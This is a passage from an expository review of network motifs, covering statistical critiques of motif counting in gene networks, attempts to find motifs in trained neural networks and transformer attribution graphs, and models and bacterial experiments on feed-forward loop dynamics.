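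Their observation about hubs is more damaging to the argument from selection. In their largest yeast network, 961 of the 997 feed-forward loops fall into 114 groups, and all the loops in a group share the same link from X to Y. One new link between two regulators with 50 common targets creates 50 loops. An excess of 33 loops in *E. coli* may therefore reflect only a few evolutionary events, and selection could have favoured each event for reasons unrelated to most of the loops. Camas and Poyatos found a related effect in *E. coli*, where a transcription factor's tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many genes it regulates.

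### Unstable p-values

In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) generated four sets of 10,000 random versions of the same *E. coli* network and tested the same pattern against each set. The estimated probability of finding so many copies of the pattern by chance ranged from 0.011, just above the usual 1% cut-off, to 10⁻²⁹.

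The swapping procedure explains the disagreement. The program makes each random network by attempting several thousand more swaps on the previous one, but successive networks remain correlated. If the possible networks form clusters with few swaps leading from one to another, a run can stay within one or two clusters. Its 10,000 samples then contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Another method draws independent networks, but it is too slow to use for most real networks.

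A second problem is that converting a Z-score into a probability requires the random counts to follow a normal distribution, but Fodor and colleagues found patterns whose counts are lopsided or have several peaks. They cite a study of fruit-fly proteins that reported a Z-score of 2,011.9, which on a normal curve corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹. No pattern in that network can have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸, because the number of possible rewirings is finite and the real network is one of them.

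Counts of different patterns also depend on each other. In random versions of the *E. coli* network, the counts of two patterns had a correlation of −0.999, so an excess of one and a shortage of the other amount to a single finding. Testing many patterns produces false positives as well. There are over 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, so about one should reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. The label "motif" can also become too broad to be useful. One study of human cells used a cut-off of 5% and called 12 of the 13 possible three-node patterns motifs.

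Some software measures a pattern's concentration, which is its count divided by the number of all connected groups of the same size. Fodor and colleagues built a family of networks in which one pattern's concentration rises exactly when its count falls, so the choice of measure determines whether that pattern is over- or under-represented.

These faults are serious, but they don't affect all motif studies equally. In 2002, Milo and colleagues used a formal cut-off that did not assume a normal distribution, and they confirmed their random counts with a second algorithm. Fodor and colleagues present striking examples but don't measure how often published motifs would fail. Their objections apply most strongly to later studies that searched for larger patterns, relied on Z-scores alone or ran the randomisation only once.

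### What related species kept

If a motif that passes every statistical test matters to the organism, one would expect related species to have kept it. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola checked this in yeast in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (2005). They combined yeast's transcription network with a map of which proteins bind to each other, found the over-represented patterns, and looked for the same genes in four other yeast species. These species are as distantly related as the members of the whole chordate phylum, which includes all vertebrates. For each group of three connected genes, they tested whether the genes tended to be present or absent together. This tendency was no stronger in the 481 instances of motifs than in the 9,962 three-gene patterns as a whole (p = 0.348), though both differed from random sets of three genes.

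This result is evidence against the idea that evolution preserves motifs as units, but it is based only on which genes are present in each species. A species can keep all three genes of a feed-forward loop but lose the regulatory links between them, or it can lose one gene and replace it with another in the same role. Testing whether evolution preserves the links would require a regulatory map of each species.

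Mazurie and colleagues also examined well-understood pathways to see whether the motifs in them do anything. In the system that protects yeast from toxic substances, the regulators Pdr1 and Pdr3 form eight feed-forward loops with their targets. These loops can filter out brief signals only if Pdr1 strongly controls Pdr3 and the targets need both. But the link between the two regulators is weak, they respond to different signals, and they need not be active at the same time. Yeast cells choose between mating and growing in long filaments by chemically modifying existing proteins, not through a similar loop that looks well placed to control the choice. A map of transcription doesn't show these modifications.

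Their reading of a third case is less convincing. When good nitrogen sources run out, the protein Gln3 switches on genes for using poorer ones. It also switches on two repressors, which build up after a delay and shut those genes down again. Mazurie and colleagues write that the currently accepted mechanism can be described without any reference to the motifs. But a regulator that activates its targets directly and represses them through an intermediate is an incoherent feed-forward loop. Their census had flagged other patterns in that part of the network, so the example shows only that a census can miss the small pattern that produces the behavior.

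Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, measured function separately from frequency. They took the parts of the yeast network that are active under five conditions and tested whether the genes in each three-node pattern tend to share a known biological role. For some patterns they did, which supports the view that local wiring matters. But the feed-forward loop was over-represented under three conditions and enriched for shared roles under only one of them, an overlap no better than chance (p = 0.28). Konagurthu and Lesk later tested networks from the same source and found the loop over-represented under only one of those three conditions, so the frequency result is also in doubt.

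Meshi and colleagues also found that two patterns had shared roles when cells were under stress or changing food source, and that 96% of these patterns' instances consisted of genes with no recognisable counterpart in yeast's direct ancestors. Young circuits can evidently be useful, so a lack of ancient conservation is poor evidence that a pattern has no function.

The best evidence that the feed-forward loop is conserved across species comes from plants. *ComPlEx*, a comparison of thale cress, poplar and rice, grouped genes by biological role and looked for patterns highly enriched in the same group in all three species. The feed-forward loop met this test in 41% of the groups, more than any other pattern, and the bi-fan in 35%. However, these networks link genes whose activity rises and falls together. If X varies with Y and Y varies with Z, then X often varies with Z, so this method tends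 to produce triangles in every species.

### By-products of duplication

Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces between the curves in a row of arches. Masons often decorate them so richly that they look like the purpose of the design. *The Spandrels of Ecological Architecture* uses the ceiling of Bath Abbey to explain that they are mainly a by-product of the arches. In a 2006 paper, Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde asked whether network motifs are the spandrels of the cell. Fodor and colleagues list that paper among several similar challenges to the idea of motifs.

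Over-represented patterns can be by-products of how genomes grow. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the copy at first keeps the original's links. If a regulator X has one target Z, copying Z gives X two targets. Copying X then gives two regulators that each act on both targets, a pattern called a bi-fan. Adding a link from X to its copy creates two feed-forward loops. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* illustrates how common motifs arise from such copying and linking. None of these steps requires selection for the pattern. The standard test relies on random edge-swapping, which doesn't include copying, so it counts patterns produced by duplication as motifs.

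Kuo, Banzhaf and Leier (2006) studied an artificial gene network that grew by duplicating its whole genome and letting the copies diverge. Fodor and colleagues cite this study, along with the work of Solé and Valverde, as evidence that the p-values of motifs are unstable as networks evolve, and infer that selection can't act on motifs at all. That inference is too strong. A loop can benefit a cell whether or not it is statistically unusual, so selection can preserve the loop while its p-value drifts.

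Real genomes offer a partial test. About 100 million years ago, an ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome, and biologists can still identify many of the resulting gene pairs. Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, used these pairs to trace where individual motifs came from. They found two main sources, the duplication of transcription factors and the rewiring of links under positive selection. According to Sterner's account of their results, duplicated transcription factors produced the great majority of the bi-fan groups that date from the genome duplication, and these groups then made it easier for feed-forward loops to form.

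An earlier study by Conant and Wagner (2003) is the most common citation for the opposite view. As Meshi and colleagues summarise it, the motifs of *E. coli* and yeast are unlikely to descend from an ancestral circuit that was copied repeatedly. Unrelated genes came to form the same pattern independently, which Conant and Wagner called convergent evolution. Independent origins are weaker evidence of selection for a three-link pattern than for wings in unrelated animals, because random networks with the same hubs also produce several feed-forward loops from unrelated nodes. The finding is also compatible with Ward and Thornton's, since copying one regulator can create new motifs without copying a whole circuit. It therefore counts against only one neutral explanation, the repeated copying of whole circuits.

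A motif that began as a by-product can still be useful now. A cell may come to depend on a loop that arose by accident, just as spandrels, a by-product of building with arches, make good surfaces for paintings.

### What a count licenses and what to hold fixed

If the statistics are sound, a motif count shows that a network departs from one particular null model and in which direction. That justifies looking for a cause, and selection is one candidate. Konagurthu and Lesk distinguish two meanings of "selected for function". One is that evolution favoured feed-forward loops as a type because they suit a certain task, and the other is that a particular loop does a particular job in its place. Frequency can be relevant to the first claim but can't settle the second, since an organism may depend on a pattern that occurs only once. Conversely, *An approach to evaluate the topological significance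 of motifs* found that over-represented patterns were generally no more important than others for holding a network together.

To show that selection caused an excess, researchers need a baseline that already includes the other plausible causes. For a nervous system, this means preserving the distances between connected neurons and the general direction of flow, as well as the degrees and mutual links. For a gene network, it means generating the comparison networks by duplication, loss and rewiring at realistic rates. Sterner argues that knowledge of evolutionary history is indispensable for this. He adds that the usual randomised networks would probably all kill a real cell, so researchers who use them are comparing a working network with broken ones.

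Each kind of network needs its own baseline, so comparisons between kinds can easily mislead. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues raised this objection to the superfamilies, which group networks of neurons with developmental gene networks after measuring both against the same null model. If that model ignores the effect of distance on connections between neurons and the effect of duplication on gene networks, those omissions may explain part of the similarity.

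The baseline also has to reflect how biologists compiled the network. Monteiro, Pedreira and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing regulatory features of the current transcriptional network of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, compared the yeast network used in the early motif studies, which had 1,079 links, with a then-current database of 195,470. Only 11,486 of the links in the database have direct evidence both that the transcription factor binds near the gene and that changing the factor changes the gene's activity. The over-representation of motifs varied with the version of the network, so a motif should at least remain over-represented when the standard of evidence changes.

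Keeping more properties of the original network fixed in the randomised networks isn't always better. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) gives an extreme case from a network of 17 tourists and the 80 sites they rated. Of its three-node patterns, 84.7% consist of one tourist linked to two sites, which an earlier, unpublished analysis presented as a fact about tourist behaviour. But every randomised network preserves the number of sites each tourist rated and therefore has the same count of this pattern, so the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score is undefined. The high percentage only reflects that the average tourist has many links and the average site has few.

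Every baseline that preserves hubs has a milder version of this problem. If selection favoured hubs, such a baseline treats the result of selection as chance and can hide a real effect. The anchored motifs that Fodor and colleagues propose relax the constraint on degrees. They count a pattern separately for each node that occupies one chosen position, and each count has a known distribution in a simple random model. But relaxing the constraint lets hubs affect the count again, so no choice of baseline can by itself separate selection for a pattern from selection for hubs.

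Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested comparing species. Once biologists have network maps of several organisms, they could test whether the same motif performs the same task, such as controlling the production of a particular protein, in different species more often than expected. This would link the motif directly to a task, which counting patterns within one network can't do.

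## Motif counts in trained networks

Researchers have looked for motifs in trained networks by reading weights and by counting patterns. Many neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are rotated, resized or recoloured copies of one another. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern equivariance. The weight from one detector to another also roughly equals the weight between their copies when both are rotated by the same angle. For example, an early curve detector of any orientation excites the later curve detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one facing the opposite way.

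This saves a reader a lot of work. Ten early and ten later curve detectors form 100 pairs, but if the weights depend only on the angle between the two detectors in a pair, there are only ten sets of weights to understand. Where hue varies as well as orientation, the two reductions multiply. Olah estimates that equivariance can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of as much as 50, although he doesn't show the calculation.

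Nobody compared these neurons with a randomised network, but the architecture provides another comparison. InceptionV1 reuses its weights across the image, which automatically gives it copies of each detector at different positions. Nothing in the design requires rotated copies, so training must have produced them. Researchers can also check a family directly by rotating an image that activates one curve detector and watching the next one activate instead. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors.

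Another pattern, "unioning over cases", appears in the neurons that recognise dogs. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised, since the network could have ignored direction and detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that there are also more direct routes to these later neurons.

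Olah compares this circuit to the toggle switch of gene networks, in which two genes repress each other and activate themselves. In a layered network, each layer corresponds to one step in time, so "left" in one layer excites "left" in the next and inhibits "right". The result is a bi-fan with two positive and two negative arrows.

The dog-head circuit stands out by the signs and strengths of its weights, which a plain count of bi-fans ignores, so counting would never have found it. A pair of fully connected layers with 1,000 neurons each contains about 250 billion bi-fans. Edge-swapping can't provide a baseline either, because every edge that a swap would create already exists. Each randomised network is identical to the real one, so the Z-score is undefined. These problems arise because standard motif methods assume sparse graphs, as Olah warned.

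### The loop in the Dallas graph

Attribution graphs are sparser, because researchers prune them to make them readable. In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote features that make the model say "Austin". The Dallas features also promote the "Austin" features directly. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's terms, with Dallas as X, Texas as Y and Austin as Z, and that such converging paths are common in their graphs.

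They tested the graph by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas features were still present and favoured Austin through the shortcut, so at that strength of intervention the route through the state outweighed it. This is good evidence for the two-step route but weaker evidence about the loop as a unit, since nobody removed the shortcut alone to see what it adds.

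The loop also appears in a simplified diagram, in which the researchers merged features with related meanings by hand. Merging can create a feed-forward loop even if no three individual features form one, for example when one Dallas feature promotes Texas and a different Dallas feature promotes Austin. The choice of groups also varies a good deal. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced much the same prompt in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and got 1,182 features. Their program sorted 458 of them into eight groups, whereas a person had picked 21 features and made five groups.

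Case studies can't show how common the loop is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and drew their examples from those.

### An early count, and experiments with chosen wiring

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Zambra, Testolin and Maritan tried to count motifs in a trained network before attribution graphs existed. Their network had layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons, with 860 weights, and learned to sort artificial data into four classes. They treated weights near zero as absent, grouped the others by sign and strength, and ran FANMOD, a standard motif-counting program, on the result. Feed-forward loops were impossible because each layer fed only the next, so the researchers looked at patterns of four and six nodes.

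Zambra and colleagues found that two four-node patterns stood out in trained networks, whatever the data or the starting weights. One was the diamond, in which a node acts on two others that both act on a fourth. They called the other "bi-parallel", but Milo and colleagues had used that name for the diamond, so Zambra's group may have meant the bi-fan. They noted that cells' signalling networks have the same two motifs and suggested that the two kinds of network might process information in similar ways.

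But the two patterns were already the most significant before training, when the weights were random. This is because FANMOD's null model preserves degrees but not layers. If it swaps the targets of an arrow from the input layer to the first hidden layer and an arrow from the first hidden layer to the second, one new arrow skips a layer and the other connects two neurons in the same layer. Almost any layered network will look unusual beside networks made this way. Zambra and colleagues raised this possibility and proposed starting a network with the rare patterns to see whether training removes them.

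They also observed that networks learned fastest with the methods of setting initial weights that gave the sharpest starting profile, and suggested that the motifs helped. Those methods also start with larger weights, which push more connections over the cut-off and could speed up learning on their own.

Researchers can avoid the null model if they build networks with chosen wiring and measure what each can do. Talpir and Schneidman (2026) did this in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, using networks whose neurons feed back to one another over three time steps. They took all 4,096 ways to wire four neurons and trained each on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, the rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to every combination of four bits. They scored each wiring by the share of functions it learned perfectly in at least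 one of ten attempts.

Wirings with feedback loops of two or three neurons tended to score higher, and they were often the sparsest ones able to compute a given function. The numbers of connections, two-neuron loops and three-neuron loops together predicted most of the variation in scores. A full count of three-node patterns predicted the scores almost perfectly, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. Only 218 of the 4,096 wirings are distinct if one ignores which neuron is which. Talpir and Schneidman describe splitting the networks at random into a training half and a test half, so nearly every test network would have a relabelled copy in the training half, with identical counts and an identical score.

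Their experiments on networks of 10 to 100 neurons are more convincing, because changing the wiring and measuring the result gives better evidence of function than an unusual motif count. Random networks without any cycles did poorly. To test whether cycles help only by spreading the input to more neurons, they also built networks without three-neuron cycles in which each input still reached many neurons within three steps. These did poorly too. Adding three-neuron cycles to random networks improved them, mostly the sparse ones. *Functional building blocks of neural networks*, also from 2026, reports that the mix of three-node patterns can make recurrent networks either more robust or more flexible. However, the pattern that helps in Talpir and Schneidman's experiments is the feedback loop, which a transformer can't contain within a single pass.

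### Ninety-nine graphs

Attribution graphs let researchers apply the original test to connections that training produced. Michael J. Kenney's tool circuit-motifs counts three-node patterns in these graphs. Kenney described a run on 99 graphs in a forum post in February 2026, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) drew attention to the tool that April. The post carries the site's automated rejection notice, which cites a rule against work that relies on language models. The notice does not concern the counts, but they are best treated as a worked example rather than an established result.

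The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes and came from prompts on arithmetic, code, factual recall, safety and other tasks. Kenney compared each with 1,000 randomised versions. By the post's description, these kept every node's in-degree and out-degree and allowed arrows only from earlier to later layers, so they could contain no cycles. The reported scores are incompatible with that description:

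| Pattern | Reported result | What the described baseline permits |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | Over-represented in all 99 graphs, mean Z +25.7 | Any score |
| Chain (X → Y → Z, no shortcut) | Over-represented in 97%, mean Z +19.8 | The loop's score with the sign reversed |
| Three-node feedback loop | Under-represented in 98% | No score (count always zero) |
| Five patterns with one two-way link | Under-represented in 99–100%, mean Z −15 to −17 | No score (count always zero) |

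An attribution graph has no feedback loops or two-way links. If the randomised graphs had none either, the observed count, the expected count and the standard deviation would all be zero, and the Z-score would be undefined. A Z-score of −15 is possible only if these patterns are common in the randomised graphs.

The chain counts independently support the same conclusion. As in the microbes' profiles, when degrees are fixed, each additional feed-forward loop removes exactly one chain, so without cycles the Z-scores for loops and chains must be equal and opposite. Kenney reports that both are strongly over-represented, which can happen only if the randomised graphs contained cycles or two-way links, or did not preserve the degrees.

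A network without cycles almost inevitably gets a high score for the feed-forward loop when it is compared with randomised graphs that contain cycles. Every triangle in such a network is a feed-forward loop, as in the network whose links all ran from older to newer nodes, whereas only six of a triangle's eight possible orientations are feed-forward loops when arrows point at random.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Kenney's graph for a prompt asking how to make a bomb has 69 nodes and 876 arrows, and its feed-forward loops have a Z-score of +19.0. A random graph of the same size with no structure except an order, in which each node connects to each later one with probability 0.373, would have about 2,700 feed-forward loops. If we shuffle its arrows, keeping the degrees but not the order, the formula A × B × C / E³ used for *E. coli* predicts about 2,400. Shuffling also creates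 dozens of two-way links, and the count excludes any triple containing one, so the figure falls to about 1,900. The random graph therefore has about 40% more loops than its shuffled versions. Since the standard deviation is only a few per cent of the mean, its Z-score would be somewhere around ten.

That accounts for perhaps half of the reported score. Skip connections, the distance between layers and the pruning of weak edges could all contribute to the rest.

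A feed-forward loop needs an arrow that skips the middle node's layer. Zambra's network had no such arrows, but a transformer's residual stream lets each layer act directly on all later ones. In a graph as dense as the bomb-prompt graph, more than a third of two-step paths would by chance also have an arrow from the first node straight to the last, compared with about 0.3% for *E. coli*. Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* that counts mislead when many copies of a pattern share the same nodes and edges. For example, ten features that all connect forward to one another form a single dense cluster but contain 120 feed-forward loops.

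Distance produces clusters too, as it did in the toy grid network that had the worm's motifs. The strongest feed-forward loop Kenney found in a Dallas graph runs from the word "state" to a feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2, and all three nodes concern that word. The residual stream carries information forward unchanged unless a later layer alters it, so features in neighbouring layers often detect the same thing and connect to each other. The method of extracting features also affects which motif scores highest. Kenney compared graphs of 21 prompts made with two kinds of auxiliary network. The feed-forward loop scored highest for all 21 when each layer had its own network, but the chain narrowly led for 13 when features could write to several later layers at once.

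Pruning favours converging paths, because a feature stays in the graph only if it contributes enough to the output. Kenney varied the pruning cut-off on one graph and got profiles with cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. Profiles from different tasks were just as similar (0.90 to 0.998), which Kenney interprets as a universal backbone. But ten of the 16 three-node patterns contain a cycle or a two-way link, so they never occur in an attribution graph. Any graph without cycles will score negatively on most of these ten against a baseline that allows them, which makes all the profiles alike. Kenney also found that the scores of 11 patterns differed between tasks. At least five of those 11 must be among the ten that never occur, so their scores can differ only because the randomised graphs differ.

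### A baseline that could give an answer

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission that reports no experiments of its own, sets out conditions for borrowing such methods from network neuroscience. A transformer can be represented by many different graphs. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, connect features in the same layer that are active together, which gives a very different graph from tracing influence across layers. Researchers should therefore state what the nodes and edges are and which prompts they used. They should separate positive from negative effects or say how they combined them, keep directed measures directed, and fix a cut-off or a density. The null model should preserve the architecture, density, degrees and layer order. Researchers should also name in advance a behaviour that the graph is supposed to predict.

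For attribution graphs, the null model meets its conditions if researchers swap the targets of two arrows only when both arrows start in the same layer and at the same word, and both end in the same layer and at the same word. Every new arrow then still points forward, and the swaps preserve all degrees and the number of arrows between each pair of layers. They also control for distance. Researchers can check the program by confirming that no randomised graph contains feedback patterns and that the scores for loops and chains cancel. Small graphs may allow very few such swaps, so researchers would need to use large graphs or pool many prompts.

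Three-node patterns would reveal little even with a correct baseline. In an acyclic graph with fixed degrees, the number of feed-forward loops determines the count of every other three-node pattern. All graphs with more feed-forward loops than the baseline therefore have the same normalised profile, whatever their task. *A Path Already Walked* proposes to test whether motif profiles can group fine-tuned models by their behaviour, and says the idea fails if the profiles collapse under a proper null model. Three-node profiles of attribution graphs must collapse for the reason above, so the test needs four-node patterns or edge signs.

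Signs are the more promising choice because the layer order doesn't determine them. If a fraction f of the arrows is positive and signs are assigned at random, the expected share of coherent loops is (1 + (2f − 1)³)/2, which is 76% when 90% of the arrows are positive. A researcher could shuffle the signs among arrows that connect the same two layers and check whether coherent loops, like the one from Dallas to Austin, are more common in the original graph than in the shuffled ones.

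*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) presents a method that doesn't require choosing a null model in advance. The method searches for the set of patterns that together give the shortest description of the network, which also deals with overlaps between patterns. The paper tests it on the wiring of biological nervous systems. On an attribution graph, the method would presumably need to take the layer order as given, or it would attribute savings in description length to the feed-forward loop that are due to the layer order.

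None of these baselines removes the effect of pruning, which happens before the count. To control for it, researchers could run the whole procedure, from extracting features to discarding weak edges, on an untrained copy of the model. The results may well be surprising. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 finding that features from untrained transformers can score about as well as those from trained ones on standard measures of interpretability.

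Birardi and Paulo's own experiment is a good example of how to meet the last requirement, a link to behaviour. They suppressed their groups of features for one US state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. The rate was 0.7% with random features matched in number and distribution over layers, and 4.2% with the features that had the most influence in the graph. The same design would work for motifs. A researcher could disable features that occupy the middle position in many feed-forward loops and, separately, features from the same layers that have the same degrees and influence but occupy that position in fewer loops. If the two sets had the same effect on the answer, the loops would add nothing to what degree and influence already predict.

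## Models and live-cell measurements of what a motif does

Motif counts don't show how a circuit behaves over time, so Alon's group also wrote equations for a motif, calculated how its output should respond to a change in its input, and looked for that response in living bacteria. Mangan and Alon did the calculation for the feed-forward loop in 2003. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, counted 138 loops in the *E. coli* map of the time, again mostly of two types. In the common coherent type, all three links activate. In the common incoherent type, X activates Y and Z, and Y represses Z.

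### How a coherent loop delays its output

Take the coherent type, and suppose that the cell makes Z only when X and Y are both active. This is AND logic. X is already in the cell, but it can't act until a signal molecule switches it on at time zero. The cell then starts to make Y at a constant rate β and loses Y at a rate proportional to the amount present:

dY/dt = β − αY

If there is no Y at the start, the solution is

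Y(t) = Y_st (1 − e^(−αt)), where Y_st = β/α.

Y_st is the steady level, at which production and loss balance. If Y begins to act on Z when it reaches a threshold K, then setting Y(t) = K gives the delay before production of Z starts:

T_on = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

Most proteins in *E. coli* are stable, so their concentration falls mainly because cells grow and divide. In a cell that divides every 30 minutes, α is ln 2/30, or about 0.023 per minute. A threshold at half of Y's steady level gives a delay of 30 minutes, and a threshold at a tenth gives about 4.6 minutes. If the threshold is higher than the steady level, Z never switches on.

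When the signal disappears, X becomes inactive and the AND condition fails, so production of Z stops at once, although the Z already made takes time to dilute. Mangan and Alon called this asymmetry between switching on and switching off a sign-sensitive delay. A signal shorter than T_on produces no Z, so the loop filters out brief pulses.

The filter works less well on repeated pulses, because some Y remains between them. With a 30-minute delay, a single 20-minute pulse has no effect on Z, but it raises Y to 37% of its steady level. Ten minutes after the pulse ends, Y is still at 29%. A second 20-minute pulse starting then brings Y to its threshold in only 15 minutes, so the cell makes Z for the last five minutes of the pulse.

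With OR logic, either X or Y is enough. Z starts as soon as X does, but it continues after X stops, until Y has decayed from Y_st to K. That takes

T_off = (1/α) ln(Y_st/K).

The two kinds of logic respond in opposite ways to a change in the threshold. These are the delays for a cell that divides every 30 minutes:

| K/Y_st | AND logic: delay in starting Z | OR logic: delay in stopping Z |
|---|---|---|
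| 0.1 | 4.6 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

An AND loop therefore prevents a response to a brief signal, whereas an OR loop maintains the response through a brief loss of signal. Both loops have the same arrows, and the logic depends on how the proteins bind to the DNA near Z. For example, *Analysis of feedforward loops* points out that AND logic is impossible if only one of X and Y can bind at a time.

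### Pulses and faster responses

In the incoherent loop, production of Z starts at its full rate as soon as X becomes active. Y builds up too, and when it reaches its threshold it cuts the production of Z by a factor F. Z therefore rises at first as if towards F times its eventual steady level, and may overshoot the steady level before Y brings it down.

Biologists define the response time as the time a protein takes to reach half its steady level. Before repression begins, Z(t) = F × Z_st (1 − e^(−αt)). Setting this equal to Z_st/2 gives a response time of

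(1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)],

provided that Z gets there before Y reaches its threshold. Without repression F is 1, and the response time is one cell generation. With F = 2.5 it is about a third of a generation. The cell gains speed because it can combine a strong initial rate of production with a modest final level. A gene without the loop needs a weaker promoter (the stretch of DNA where transcription starts) to settle at the same level, and so it gets there more slowly.

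If Y shuts off Z completely, Z rises in a single pulse and then settles close to zero. Ron Weiss's group built such a circuit in *E. coli* from well-studied transcription factors and saw the pulse. This showed that the mechanism can work in a cell, but natural loops have many other connections that might interfere with it.

### Three tests in living bacteria

The feed-forward loop that controls the arabinose operon *araBAD* is coherent and has AND logic. X is Crp, which becomes active when glucose is scarce, and Y is AraC, which responds to arabinose. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon found in 2003 that expression of the operon started late after Crp became active, but there was no delay when Crp became inactive. When they added glucose, production dropped rapidly and the existing protein decayed exponentially, as happened in the lactose system, which Crp regulates without a feed-forward loop.

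The arabinose and lactose promoters differ in more than their wiring, so comparing them can't rule out every other cause of the delay. A test on the flagellum came closer to isolating the loop. In *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (2005), Kalir, Mangan and Alon studied a loop in which the master regulator FlhDC is X and the protein FliA is Y. The two regulators' effects on the flagellar operons add up, so each can drive some expression without the other. A student project page from the synthetic-biology competition iGEM (2008) describes the main comparison, between ordinary bacteria and a strain without the gene for Y. After X switched off, expression lasted longer in the ordinary bacteria, as the theory predicts for this kind of logic. Because the effects add up, one would expect expression to fade as Y dilutes rather than continue at full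 strength and then stop.

The most detailed test is of the galactose system. Crp activates *galETK*, an operon for digesting galactose, and also the gene for GalS, which represses *galETK*, so the three form an incoherent loop. Galactose relieves the repression by making GalS detach from the DNA. Experimenters can do the same with D-fucose, a related sugar that the cell can't digest.

Mangan and colleagues attached the *galETK* promoter to the gene for green fluorescent protein and put the pair into bacteria on small rings of DNA, about ten per cell. The cells' own regulators determined how brightly they glowed. The bacteria grew on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, Crp became active and the cells kept growing on mannose without a pause. A machine measured their brightness and density about every three minutes.

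| Promoter and condition | State of the loop | Time to half the steady level, in cell generations |
|---|---|---|
| *galETK*, no D-fucose | Intact | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| *galETK*, saturating D-fucose | Repression relieved | More than 1 |
| *galETK* without its main repressor binding site | Link from GalS to *galETK* cut | About 1 |
| Lactose operon | No feed-forward loop | More than 1 |

A generation lasted 45 to 90 minutes, depending on the strain and the medium. With the loop intact, expression overshot its final level and then settled, as the model predicted, but with saturating D-fucose it rose steadily to its final level.

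These controls are good, but they leave the link from Crp to GalS untested. The deleted binding site also serves GalR, which represses *galETK* too but isn't controlled by Crp. A sharper test would make the cell produce GalS at a constant rate, which would cut the link from Crp but keep the repression. Mangan and colleagues discuss that design but did not build it.

The effect they timed was also small. Without D-fucose, steady expression of *galETK* rose from 0.4 units on glucose to 0.5 on mannose, with a measurement error of about 0.1. The formula gives some independent support. In a related strain, deleting the GalS gene raised expression 2.6-fold, and F = 2.6 predicts a response time of 0.31 generations, close to the measured 0.34. But the agreement may be partly luck, since the formula assumes expression starts from zero.

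The three tests are still the strongest success of the motif programme. Researchers predicted behaviour over time from a wiring diagram with its signs and logic, then measured it in natural circuits. The galactose loop is connected to other regulation. GalS represses its own gene, GalR acts on the same promoter, and the enzymes from *galETK* break down the galactose that relieves the repression. A three-node model that omits all of this still predicted the faster response. Mangan and colleagues took this as support for the idea that cells connect motifs in ways that preserve what each one does, much as engineers combine standard circuits.

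The loop's benefit to the bacterium is less certain. The acceleration occurs when there is no galactose to digest. Mangan and colleagues suggest that when a cell runs out of glucose, it benefits from quickly making a few of the proteins that detect and import galactose, in case some appears. This is plausible, but they did not test whether bacteria grow better with the loop than without it. They also note that GalS and GalR mainly let galactose control the operon. Their experiment concerns only why Crp also controls GalS.

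### The same arrows, different behaviour

The researchers who made the successful predictions knew each link's sign and how X and Y combine, which a motif count does not provide. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, examined what happens without that information. They modelled the bi-fan with about 30 equations for protein binding to DNA and the production of RNA and protein. They compared how five versions, based on bi-fans in yeast, responded to constant inputs, hour-long pulses and successive pulses.

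Ingram and colleagues found no characteristic behaviour. In one version, each input in effect passed through to its own output. In another, a target needed both regulators, so it would stay off if only one was present. In a third, either regulator was enough, so the target would switch on. Two circuits with the same arrows and signs can therefore respond in opposite ways. They concluded that inferring what a motif does requires measured rates or recordings over time, and that both are hard to obtain.

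Their title claims more than this, however. Needing both regulators rather than either one is a difference in logic, which could count as part of a circuit's structure. The results rule out inferring a function from the arrows alone, but not inferring it from the arrows, signs and logic together, which Mangan and Alon had done for the feed-forward loop.

*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (Yang, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic model of how signals control regulators. Earlier models treated the regulator X as either on or off. In a cell, signal molecules shift X between an active and an inactive form, so some X is active even when the signal is unfavourable. Yang and colleagues included this shift, calculated how often X and Y occupy the DNA near Z, and varied how tightly each binds there.

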